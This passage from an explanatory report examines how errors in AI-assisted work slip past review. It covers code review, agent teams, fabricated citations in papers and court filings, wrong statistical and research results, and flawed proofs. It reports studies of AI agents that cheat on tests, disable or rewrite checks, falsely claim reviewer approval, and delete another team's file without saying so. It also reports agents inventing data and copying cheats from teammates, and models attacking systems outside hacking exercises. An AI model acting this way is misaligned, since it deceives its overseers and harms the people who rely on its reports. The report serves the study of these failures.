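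Reviewers also have less time for each change. Anthropic's engineers increased their output eightfold, so if they spent the same number of hours reading code as before, each line would get an eighth of the time. Haste probably does more harm to the search for subtle errors, since a crash is hard to miss, but tracing where a piece of text came from may mean opening several files. Suppose a reviewer catches 76 obvious errors with or without haste, but haste cuts her catch rate for 20 subtle errors from 20 to 5 percent. She then finds 77 errors instead of 80, so her work looks almost as thorough as before, though she catches only one subtle error instead of four.

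Some reviewers lack the knowledge to find an error, however long they look. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, analysed 621 diary entries by 207 students at Karlstad University in Sweden. The students built software in teams for eight weeks and could use any AI tools. Many turned to AI because they did not know how to do something, and for the same reason they could not tell when the AI was wrong. Some added code that seemed to work and discovered its errors only when the program ran. Others rewrote the AI's code until they understood it. The diaries cannot include errors that the students never discovered, and most professional reviewers know more than these students did.

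*Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a more encouraging experiment by Borg and colleagues with 151 professional developers. Some of the developers wrote code with an AI assistant, which cut the median time by about 31 percent. Other developers then extended the code without AI. Those given AI-assisted code took about as long, and produced work of about the same quality, as those given code written without an assistant. Any faults in the AI-assisted code did not noticeably slow the next developer, but an error that nobody ran into while extending the code would not have affected these results.

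### AI reviewers and teams of agents

AI reviewers do not get bored and can read every line of every change. Anthropic found that automated review would have stopped about a third of the bugs behind incidents on claude.ai, which is good evidence that AI reviewers help. Those bugs had already passed the company's other checks, so they were probably harder to find than the average bug.

A second reviewer helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. In the earlier calculation, 16 subtle errors survived the first reviewer. A second with the same catch rate would leave about 13 if its misses were independent of the first's, but all 16 if it missed exactly the same errors. A model that reviews its own code may repeat the assumption that caused the fault. Switching to another company's model may help less than hoped, because models' errors seem to become more alike as the models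 get more capable. Hägele and colleagues cite several papers on this, including *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025).

Agents may also check less when they work in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95 percent target, would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average.

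The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task.

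Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent kept to its own part of the program, so agents in teams were less likely to check for failures of the whole system. When they found harmful results, they more often ignored them, explained them away or treated them as someone else's job. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most effective approach was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. This combination brought teams back to about the level of a single agent.

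The experiment used only Anthropic's models, and it measured both how carefully agents checked and how they weighed safety against cost. It still shows a plausible way for faulty work to pass review, since eight parts can each do what the manager asked for but together make a program that sends sick people home.

### Cheating and false reports of success

An agent can also pass a check by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent that has to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. Cheating is hard to measure because people and AI judges can both overlook it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this by planting opportunities to cheat in its tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses them.

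The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It tests agents in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The table gives the share of runs in which each model cheated. The figures for the two Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

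| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8 |

Developers can evidently greatly reduce cheating, at least in tests like these. How often a model cheats also depends on the task. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five models it had tested on hacking exercises had cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that most would not admit it when asked. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告*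 (茄子, 2026). Some models searched the internet for the answer, and others attacked systems outside the exercise. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal every case. The institute said that cheating does not imply a humanlike intention to deceive. An agent without a persistent goal can cheat on a single task because doing so gets its work accepted.

Real sessions are better evidence of how coding agents behave in everyday work than tests that give them opportunities to cheat. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent. Some agents claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work when it had not. Others switched off tests after reasoning that they should not. A person who relies on the agent's summary in such a case wrongly believes that a check took place.

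Rejecting a cheat may not stop other agents from copying it if they can see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could look at their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated before they had seen any other submission. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent did. In experiments where an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. The rejected cheat remained in the shared record, where other agents could copy it.

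### Stricter review

People who know a project well can hold its code to a stricter standard than its tests do. The coding company Cognition built a benchmark on this idea, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). More than 20 maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, wrote tasks based on their own projects and listed their criteria for accepting a solution. The criteria cover correctness, test quality, coding style and whether the change stays within the task. A solution that fails a criterion the maintainer considers essential scores zero. Cognition says the benchmark's rate of false positives, presumably bad solutions that the grader accepts, is 81 percent lower than that of another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

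Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. An acceptable solution can still lose points, so these scores are not the share of changes a maintainer would accept. If all tasks count equally, at least 45.5 percent of Opus 5.5's solutions must have met every essential criterion, and the share is probably higher.

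The new version also widened the gap between models that had scored similarly. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6 percent and Grok 4.7 scored 47.6 percent on the previous version, but Grok fell to 28.6 percent on the new one, 17 points behind Opus. Some of the drop is due to larger tasks, so it does not measure how many faults the easier grading had missed.

Careful review can evidently find many problems that ordinary tests miss, but it takes a lot of work. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task in the first FrontierCode, and they were writing criteria for a problem whose solution they already understood.

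## Fabricated citations in scholarship and court filings

To find most of the faults described so far, someone has to work out what the right result would have been. A *fabricated citation*, a reference to a paper, court case or other source that does not exist, is much easier to catch, because a search usually shows within a minute or two whether the source exists. If people check AI-assisted work at all, they ought to catch these.

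### How a model invents a source

A language model without a search tool has no list of publications to copy from, so it writes a reference the way it writes everything else, one likely piece after another. A famous paper appears so often in the training data that the likely pieces are also the correct ones. When there is no famous paper to cite, the model may still produce a surname known in the field, a title made of the field's usual words and a journal that publishes such work. The result looks complete because references follow a strict format.

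*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, examines a fabricated reference to a 2022 review of single-session mental health treatments by Schleider, Abel and Weisz. Schleider has published on the subject, the other two have written papers with Schleider, and the volume number fits the year. The DOI, a permanent identifier that should lead to the paper, begins like the journal's real ones but leads nowhere, because the review does not exist. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells software for checking references, calls references like this "Frankenstein" citations.

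A model can also garble a reference to a real work. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, learned from an automatic notice that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) he had written in 2021, but the reference named the wrong journal and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors said a language model had suggested the reference, which got in during drafting. A model asked only to format a bibliography can also rephrase titles and alter DOIs.

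The rate of fabricated citations varies by model. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or if the name and reference number belonged to different cases. The rate fell from about 25 percent for early models to 1.23 percent for a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1. Research tools that retrieve real papers and check each citation with ordinary code fabricate citations much less often. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from such tools and found that they almost never invent one.

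### Two audits with very different counts

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that they had checked 97.1 million references in 2.5 million biomedical papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of journal articles. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

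The same month, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated that there were 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025 alone. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and three preprint archives, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. The choice of archives does not explain the gap between the two studies, because PubMed Central accounted for nearly two thirds of their estimated fabricated citations in August 2025, the last month with data.

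Much of the gap probably comes from which references each team could check. Topaz's team left out the 23 percent of references that had no PMID, the number PubMed gives each paper it lists, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). A paper that does not exist has no PMID, so most fabricated references were probably among those left out. The team could catch a fabricated reference only if it carried a real paper's PMID. A reader who commented on the Retraction Watch article suggested that this happens when publishers' software matches a reference to the nearest paper. Zhao and colleagues searched by title, so they could also check references without an identifier.

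The teams also handled false alarms differently. A real work can be hard to find because its title is misspelled or no database covers the journal. Topaz's team used an AI system to check each suspicious reference and separate fabricated references from real ones with formatting differences, such as shortened titles. They tested this step on 500 records.

Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references that they could not match to any known work, without making a final judgement on any single reference. That share had been stable until late 2022, and they attributed the later rise to fabrication. For example, if 1.0 percent of references had no match before ChatGPT and 1.3 percent had none afterwards, they would count 0.3 percent of references as fabricated and attribute the rest to ordinary errors. By August 2025 the rise had reached 0.27 percent of references in PubMed Central and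 1.91 percent in SSRN, which covers social science and law. The researchers extended the trend to the end of the year to get their total.

This method would count any other new cause of unmatched references as fabrication. But the rates were higher in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, which supports the researchers' explanation. The researchers could also have missed some fabrications, because they accepted as real any title that several papers had cited, and authors sometimes copy false references from each other.

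*Nature*'s analysis is closer to the higher count. Grounded AI's software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and the journal's reporters checked the top 100 by hand. In 65 of them, the reporters could find no source for at least one reference. Another 22 were false alarms, and 13 remained unclear. If the rate of 65 in 4,000 held for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference.

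| | *Lancet* audit | Zhao and colleagues | *Nature* |
|---|---|---|---|
| References checked | 97.1 million, all with a PMID | 111 million, with or without a PMID | Those in about 4,000 publications |
| Handling of false alarms | AI judged suspicious references one by one | Subtracted the rate from before ChatGPT | Reporters checked the 100 most suspicious publications |
| Fabricated references | 4,046 in about three years | 146,932 in 2025 (estimate) | Not counted |
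| Publications affected | 1 in 458 in 2025 | About 1 in 50, and more in some archives | About 1 in 60 |

*Nature* and Zhao's team used methods with different weaknesses, and both arrived at a rate of roughly one publication in 50 or 60. The *Lancet* count is therefore best treated as a minimum. Its trend is still informative because its method was the same for every year.

### What journals and conferences let through

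When the *Lancet* audit team checked in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98 percent of the 2,810 papers, so they had dealt with at most 56. Some of the papers were only weeks old, but others had been out for two or three years.

Editors also disagree about what to do. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, want journals to retract any paper with a fabricated reference. Topaz would retract a paper only if its conclusions depend on the invented sources. He told Retraction Watch that 91 percent of the affected papers had just one or two fabricated references, and he thinks many were honest mistakes by authors who did not check what an AI tool gave them.

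Peer review removes few of these references from accepted papers. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3 percent of the fabricated references remained. The true figure may be somewhat lower, since some of the unmatched references may be real but obscure works that journals had no reason to remove.

The 85.3 percent figure excludes papers that journals rejected. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told *Nature* that in January 2026 she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions because of fake references. Shockman says his software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers. He sells the software, but Johnston's experience supports his claim. Journals may reject many of the worst manuscripts but still miss a single bad reference in an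 otherwise normal paper.

Experts on language models also miss fabricated citations. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from three leading language processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. They found fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference, 3.7 percent of papers had at least one. The median paper cites 39 works, and about two thirds of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious references, so a reviewer who did not know the literature well would have had to check every reference to be sure of finding them.

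Some fabricated references are much cruder and list both a "Doe J" and a "Smith J" as authors. The reader who commented on the Retraction Watch article searched for this pair of names and found more than 300 suspicious articles, including a 2025 paper in a materials science journal with at least nine fabricated references.

### Invented cases in court

In law, the main record is a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A case normally qualifies only if a court decision found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). The database leaves out fabrications that no court discussed.

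People without a lawyer filed most of the documents. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Most of the rest concerned expert witnesses, prosecutors, judges and others. In England, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The reference apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases from 2026 in England and Wales with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a $21 million dispute between two oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that did not exist.

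The opposing lawyer often finds the error, as in the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers cited at least six invented decisions. When the other side and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Corrections can introduce new errors, even under scrutiny. In a later New York foreclosure appeal, described in the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, the bank's side found six nonexistent cases in the opening brief. The lawyer who had cited them called them formatting errors and cited more. The next brief admitted "a serious error" but contained still more, bringing the total to 23.

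Judges and their clerks find other fabricated citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes a magistrate judge in New York who discovered that five cases in a motion did not exist. A judge in one of the busiest courts in Texas complained of "scant resources" for finding such cases.

Hoeft reported in *Wisconsin Lawyer* in 2025 that judges had begun to fall victim to fabricated citations. In Georgia, a trial judge signed a divorce order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two nonexistent cases. The wife appealed, and the state's Court of Appeals set the order aside in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025). Later that year, two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that their staff had used AI to draft rulings with serious errors. The judges had withdrawn the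 rulings after lawyers in the two cases noticed the errors. An invented case is worse in a ruling than in a brief, because a ruling decides the dispute and other lawyers can cite it.

### Who has a reason to check

Lawyers and judges have more reason to check citations than journal reviewers do. A lawyer who shows that the other side's precedent is invented may win the motion and recover costs, and the judge has to know what the precedent says to decide the case. A journal reviewer who finds a fabricated reference gets only extra work, and can judge most papers' methods and results without opening the works they cite. Sakai and colleagues add that conference reviewers now handle many papers on unfamiliar topics under strict deadlines.

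Courts may catch a larger share, but nobody has measured it. The scholarly audits look for every fabricated reference, including those nobody had noticed before. Charlotin's database contains only those that a court noticed, and nobody knows how many others went unchallenged. An opponent without a lawyer may not know that AI invents cases, and usually has no subscription to the commercial databases where lawyers look up cases. If the opponent doesn't respond, only the court is left to check.

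### Automatic checks and false alarms

Software can look up references far faster than people can, but many of the references it flags are real. Suppose a checker catches 85 percent of fabricated references and wrongly flags 1 percent of real ones. At the rate Zhao and colleagues found in PubMed Central, 10,000 references would include 27 fabricated ones. The checker would flag 23 of those and about 100 real ones, so about four out of five flagged references would be real.

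Real checks also flag many papers that have no fabricated references. Sakai and colleagues compared cited titles with several databases and flagged 2,950 papers, of which only 295 contained a fabricated reference. Of the papers with a single flag, 5 percent had a fabricated reference, compared with 77 percent of those with four or more flags. An editor short of time could check only the papers with several flags, but would then miss most of those with fabricated references.

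The machine learning conference ICLR has done the most to check submissions. The company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations for the 2026 conference and flagged 9,000 of them, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for people to check. At five minutes each, checking the flagged citations would take 750 hours. The organisers told *Nature* that they rejected every paper found to contain a fabricated reference, but would not say how many there were. Some publishers, including Frontiers and IOP Publishing, now screen submissions too.

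Legal citations are harder to check because no free database contains every American court decision. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old legal briefs and had AI agents look for them. The agent that found the largest share, which ran on GPT-5, caught 84 percent of the errors, but only 41 percent of its alarms were correct. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 caught 63 percent, and 76 percent of its alarms were correct. The test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in the free database CourtListener did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two thirds as fabricated, while GPT-5 searched further and flagged a quarter. Canada has a free national database, and one tribunal there said that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free checking tools from the Free Law Project, the American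 nonprofit that runs CourtListener.

### Penalties

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain clear evidence that nobody checked the AI's output, such as fabricated references. The ban covers every listed author, and afterwards they can post only papers that a reputable journal or conference has already accepted (Economist Writing Every Day, 2026). The Times Higher Education headline *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* sums up one objection. A ban can deter only authors who expect to be caught, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that, before the policy, 78.8 percent of fabricated references submitted to arXiv passed its moderators, whose job was not to audit reference lists. The data in both large audits end before May, so they cannot show whether the policy has helped.

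American courts have punished lawyers for fabricated citations since *Mata*, where the fine was $5,000. Among the entries for lawyers that list a dollar amount, Vaquill found a median penalty of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000, including orders to pay the other side's fees. In June 2026 a federal appeals court also suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. For a long time the penalties had little visible effect. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, used Charlotin's database to report 11 American cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 by late July.

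The number of recorded cases has since begun to fall. Worldwide, Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by 23 November. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and says that fabrications are not a major problem because there are so few cases. Liu and colleagues argued in June that better models would not solve the problem, but the newest ChatGPT model in their comparison dates from late 2025. Heavier penalties and wider checking may also have contributed to the decline. Some of the drop could be temporary, since a court may rule on a filing months after receiving it, and Charlotin then has to find the decision.

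Lawyers may also be making a different kind of error. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi said the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. The cited case may well exist, so a search for its name won't reveal the error. Someone has to read the decision to see that it does not support the argument. Tay found the same kind of error in research tools that no longer invent papers, and Zhao and colleagues think it is already more common in science than outright fabrication.

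## Wrong results in AI-assisted research and analysis

A real number can mislead when it is used to support a claim about something else, just as a real court case can be cited for an argument it does not support. One AI agent wrote in a research paper that a quantum computing technique multiplied the count of a basic operation by 1.57. The agent's files did contain 1.57, but as the time in seconds that one step of a program had taken. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, noticed the mix-up because they compared what the number meant in the paper with what it meant in the files. Checking only that the number appeared in the files would have missed the error.

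Errors that people cannot catch by looking something up fall into four kinds. An AI system may invent data or results, write correct code that computes the wrong quantity, draw an unjustified conclusion from a sound calculation, or write a convincing mathematical proof with a false step.

### Correct code for the wrong quantity

Suppose an official asks a data-analysis agent which of two countries has the higher unemployment rate. The agent finds the right data:

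| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| People of working age | 6,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Labour force (working or looking for work) | 4,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Unemployed | 320,000 | 350,000 |
| Unemployed as a share of the labour force | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| Unemployed as a share of people of working age | 5.3% | 5.8% |

The unemployment rate is a share of the labour force, so country A has the higher rate. If the agent divides by everyone of working age instead, it reports 5.3 and 5.8 percent and wrongly names country B as the higher. The division is correct, the program runs, and both figures look like ordinary unemployment rates. The official has no reason to doubt the answer unless she reads the code or knows the published rates.

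In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) measured how often AI analysis of data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, gives wrong results. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions, such as how far women's unemployment differs from men's, three times each under each of four conditions. Necula had computed the right answers beforehand from saved copies of the data. An answer counted as correct only if the values, the unit and the selection of data all matched.

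When the model had only the question and the name of the dataset, 71 of its 90 programs ran, and 46 of those 71 (65 percent) gave a wrong answer with no sign of an error. The usual mistake was selecting the wrong slice of the data. Giving the model a description of the dataset's codes and units cut the number of wrong slices from 39 to 4, and the share of silently wrong answers fell to 33 percent. Letting the model try again when a program failed lowered that share to between 21 and 23 percent.

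The model got 69 of 90 answers right whether or not it saw the error messages before trying again. Error messages can help fix code that crashes, but dividing by the wrong population doesn't produce one. Sonnet 5 was not Anthropic's strongest model, and Necula had switched off its extended reasoning, so a better setup would probably make fewer mistakes. The dataset description should still help there too, because a model can't work out by reasoning alone what an undocumented code means.

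Other tests of data-analysis agents found similar problems. In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), a Gemini model made errors in 72 of 173 analyses of health data, and an agent built for the job made errors in 42. Mishandled data was the most common problem for both. *Fail Loudly* (2026) reports that silent errors persisted even in an agent that repeatedly checked its plans and results.

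### Invented results and misplaced numbers

Agents sometimes make up data, though *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes this as rare. In one of its examples, an agent was writing a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. A tool returned a message that the numbers in one study were inside images it could not read, and that it could not make them up. The agent then filled in average weight gains from its own assumptions and reported pooled effects with a p-value of 0.047. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers commonly treat values below 0.05 as significant. The agent labeled the step a "reconstruction" in its code.

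Reviewer feedback can encourage an AI writing agent to invent results. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), an AI reviewer criticized a paper for having too few ablation studies, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. The writing agent often responded by adding ablation studies that nobody had run, and the paper's review score went up. Explicitly telling the agent not to invent results stopped this only when it also had enough real results to write about.

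In the largest recent test of research agents, the agents failed to describe their work accurately much more often than they showed signs of cheating. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, how they would extend their own published or forthcoming papers. This produced 15 problems, and nine agents each wrote a follow-up paper on every one, with the original code and data and no time limit. GPT-6 Astra then compared the papers with the agents' code and logs.

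None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra's papers passed that check 11 times out of 15, GPT-5.6 Sol's 6 times and Claude Opus 5.5's 4 times. None of the other six agents' papers passed. A single failed item was enough to fail a paper, and some of the failures were small. One agent reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions when it had run nine. The judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 52 percent of its checks for mismatches, but found results typed directly into the code in only 1 percent of its checks for those.

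Astra graded its own papers and ranked them first, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again. Opus also put OpenAI's agents clearly ahead, so favouritism probably does not explain the ranking. But the overall failure rate depends heavily on which model grades the papers, because Opus passed 12 of the 30 on integrity and Astra had passed only 6.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers by hand. Of 211 reported results in a sample of the papers, 53 had no proper support. Six of these were missing from the agent's files, and the other 47 were numbers from the files that the agent had put in the wrong place, like the 1.57. One agent reported the accuracy of the old method as that of its new one, and another gave a standard deviation, a measure of scatter, as if it were an error rate. The sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy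 to trace, and after correcting for this, the researchers estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers were misplaced.

Software that only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported ones. The researchers wrote a stricter program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the files. It certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were properly supported, but it could certify only about a quarter of all results. Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human checkers, accepted nearly all of the supported numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones.

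How often agents use real data also depends on the software built around the model. *YouRA* (2026) introduces a research system and compares it with two others, using three Claude models. Two analysers agreed that 27 of the 30 papers from the new system used real data, compared with 17 and 11 for the other two.

### Conclusions that go beyond the results

A paper's conclusion can be wrong even if every number in it is real and correctly labelled. Suppose a new training method is no better than the old one, and chance moves the score of each run up or down by about 1 point. An agent that runs the new method 20 times and reports only the best run will, on average, report a gain of nearly 2 points, and the reported score will match the log.

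Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Owen in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Owen removed the selection that the task did not allow. People have long selected results this way, but an agent can run a hundred variations overnight.

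A poor choice of statistical test can have a similar effect. *Grading the Grader* (2026) describes an agent that had to judge whether higher-quality blades passed inspection at least 3 percent more often than others. The agent chose the wrong form of the test, calculated a p-value of 0.006 and wrote that this "strongly suggests" that they did. An automatic inspector confirmed that the code ran without error but did not examine the choice of test. A grader that compares final numbers can show that an answer differs from the expected one, but not why.

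### Convincing proofs with a false step

In *Gödel Test* (September 2025), Feldman and Karbasi gave GPT-5 five small unsolved problems from their own branch of optimisation. They thought a good student could solve each within a day, though the fifth was harder than they expected. GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs for three, including one where it disproved what the researchers had believed and found a different valid answer. Its proofs for the other two were wrong, but they looked plausible and even convincing until the researchers examined them in detail. The successful work had smaller gaps too. In the first proof, GPT-5 used an inequality that holds only under a certain condition, which it neither stated nor checked.

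Five problems and one model are a small sample, and AI has become much better at mathematics since. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, then deleted the post because the model had only found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of those problems, had called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". By August 2026 OpenAI's Astra had solved ten long-open problems, which Bloom called "big news", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In *OEIS Open* (2026), the newest models settled 43 to 44 percent of a random sample of open conjectures about number sequences. The conjectures were stated in a form that lets a computer check the proofs.

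People still have to check proofs written in ordinary prose. The most careful test of such proofs by AI comes from First Proof, a project run by mathematicians. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues collected ten problems whose solutions nobody had published, and thirty experts refereed 39 attempted proofs by four AI systems. At least one proof was acceptable for seven of the ten problems, and one system solved a probability problem with a new approach that impressed the referees.

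The referees repeatedly noticed that the systems proved the routine parts in great detail and skimmed over the hardest steps. In some proofs, the systems justified a key claim only by appealing to "standard arguments" or by citing a paper that did not contain it. Such a proof can easily fool a hurried reader, who sees pages of correct work and a plausible reference at the hardest step.

One problem concerned a weighted average of independent yes-or-no events, each with the same probability *p*. The task was to find the values of *p* for which the average is at least *p* with probability at least *p*. One system based its answer on a lemma (an intermediate result) that it attributed to published work. The referees showed that the lemma was false by constructing a counterexample, and the lemma did not seem to appear in the cited work. A second system relied on a similar lemma and cited work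 that did not contain it. The referees pointed out that a slightly weaker version of this lemma would prove a conjecture that was still open.

Expert referees sometimes disagree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the First Proof reports to build a test for automatic proof checkers. The paper excluded one system whose proofs were full of errors and kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed, which left 16 of about 30. Some of the disagreements may have been over how serious a flaw was, but a single expert's approval is evidently weaker evidence than it seems.

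A correct proof can also settle a different question from the one intended. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 open conjectures at random from recent papers and gave them to OpenAI's models. The models proposed proofs or counterexamples for 125, and a fresh copy of the same model accepted 84 percent of these. No outside expert checked them. Some of the counterexamples exploited loose wording. One was a graph with a single point, and another was the trivial group, which has only one element. The mathematicians who posed those conjectures had probably meant to exclude such cases, so the conjectures they intended remained unresolved.

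### Faults in the answer key

The accuracy of a measured error rate depends on the accuracy of the answers used for grading. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents could revive scientific software that no longer ran and rebuild engineering programs from public specifications, and they graded the results with hidden programs. While building and auditing the test, they found 28 faults in their own graders, all but one of which they had first blamed on the model. Of these faults, 24 caused a grader to reject correct work and 2 caused it to accept wrong work.

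Agreement between models exposed several errors in the reference answers. In one case, three models calculated the same foreign-currency amounts, which contradicted the reference answer. The reference included a scaling factor that the specification never defined. In another case, though, four programs agreed with each other but not with the reference, and the reference was correct.

Grading faults that accept wrong work do more damage, because nobody disputes a good grade. One task asked for a fluid flow simulator. The grader trusted the program's own report of one measure of accuracy, and the specification included formulas for the expected results. A 134-line program that simulated nothing could get full marks by copying the formulas and reporting zero error, once the researchers had renamed one item in its output. They withdrew an earlier claim that passing the test showed an ability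 to write real simulations, although the three strongest models had written them.

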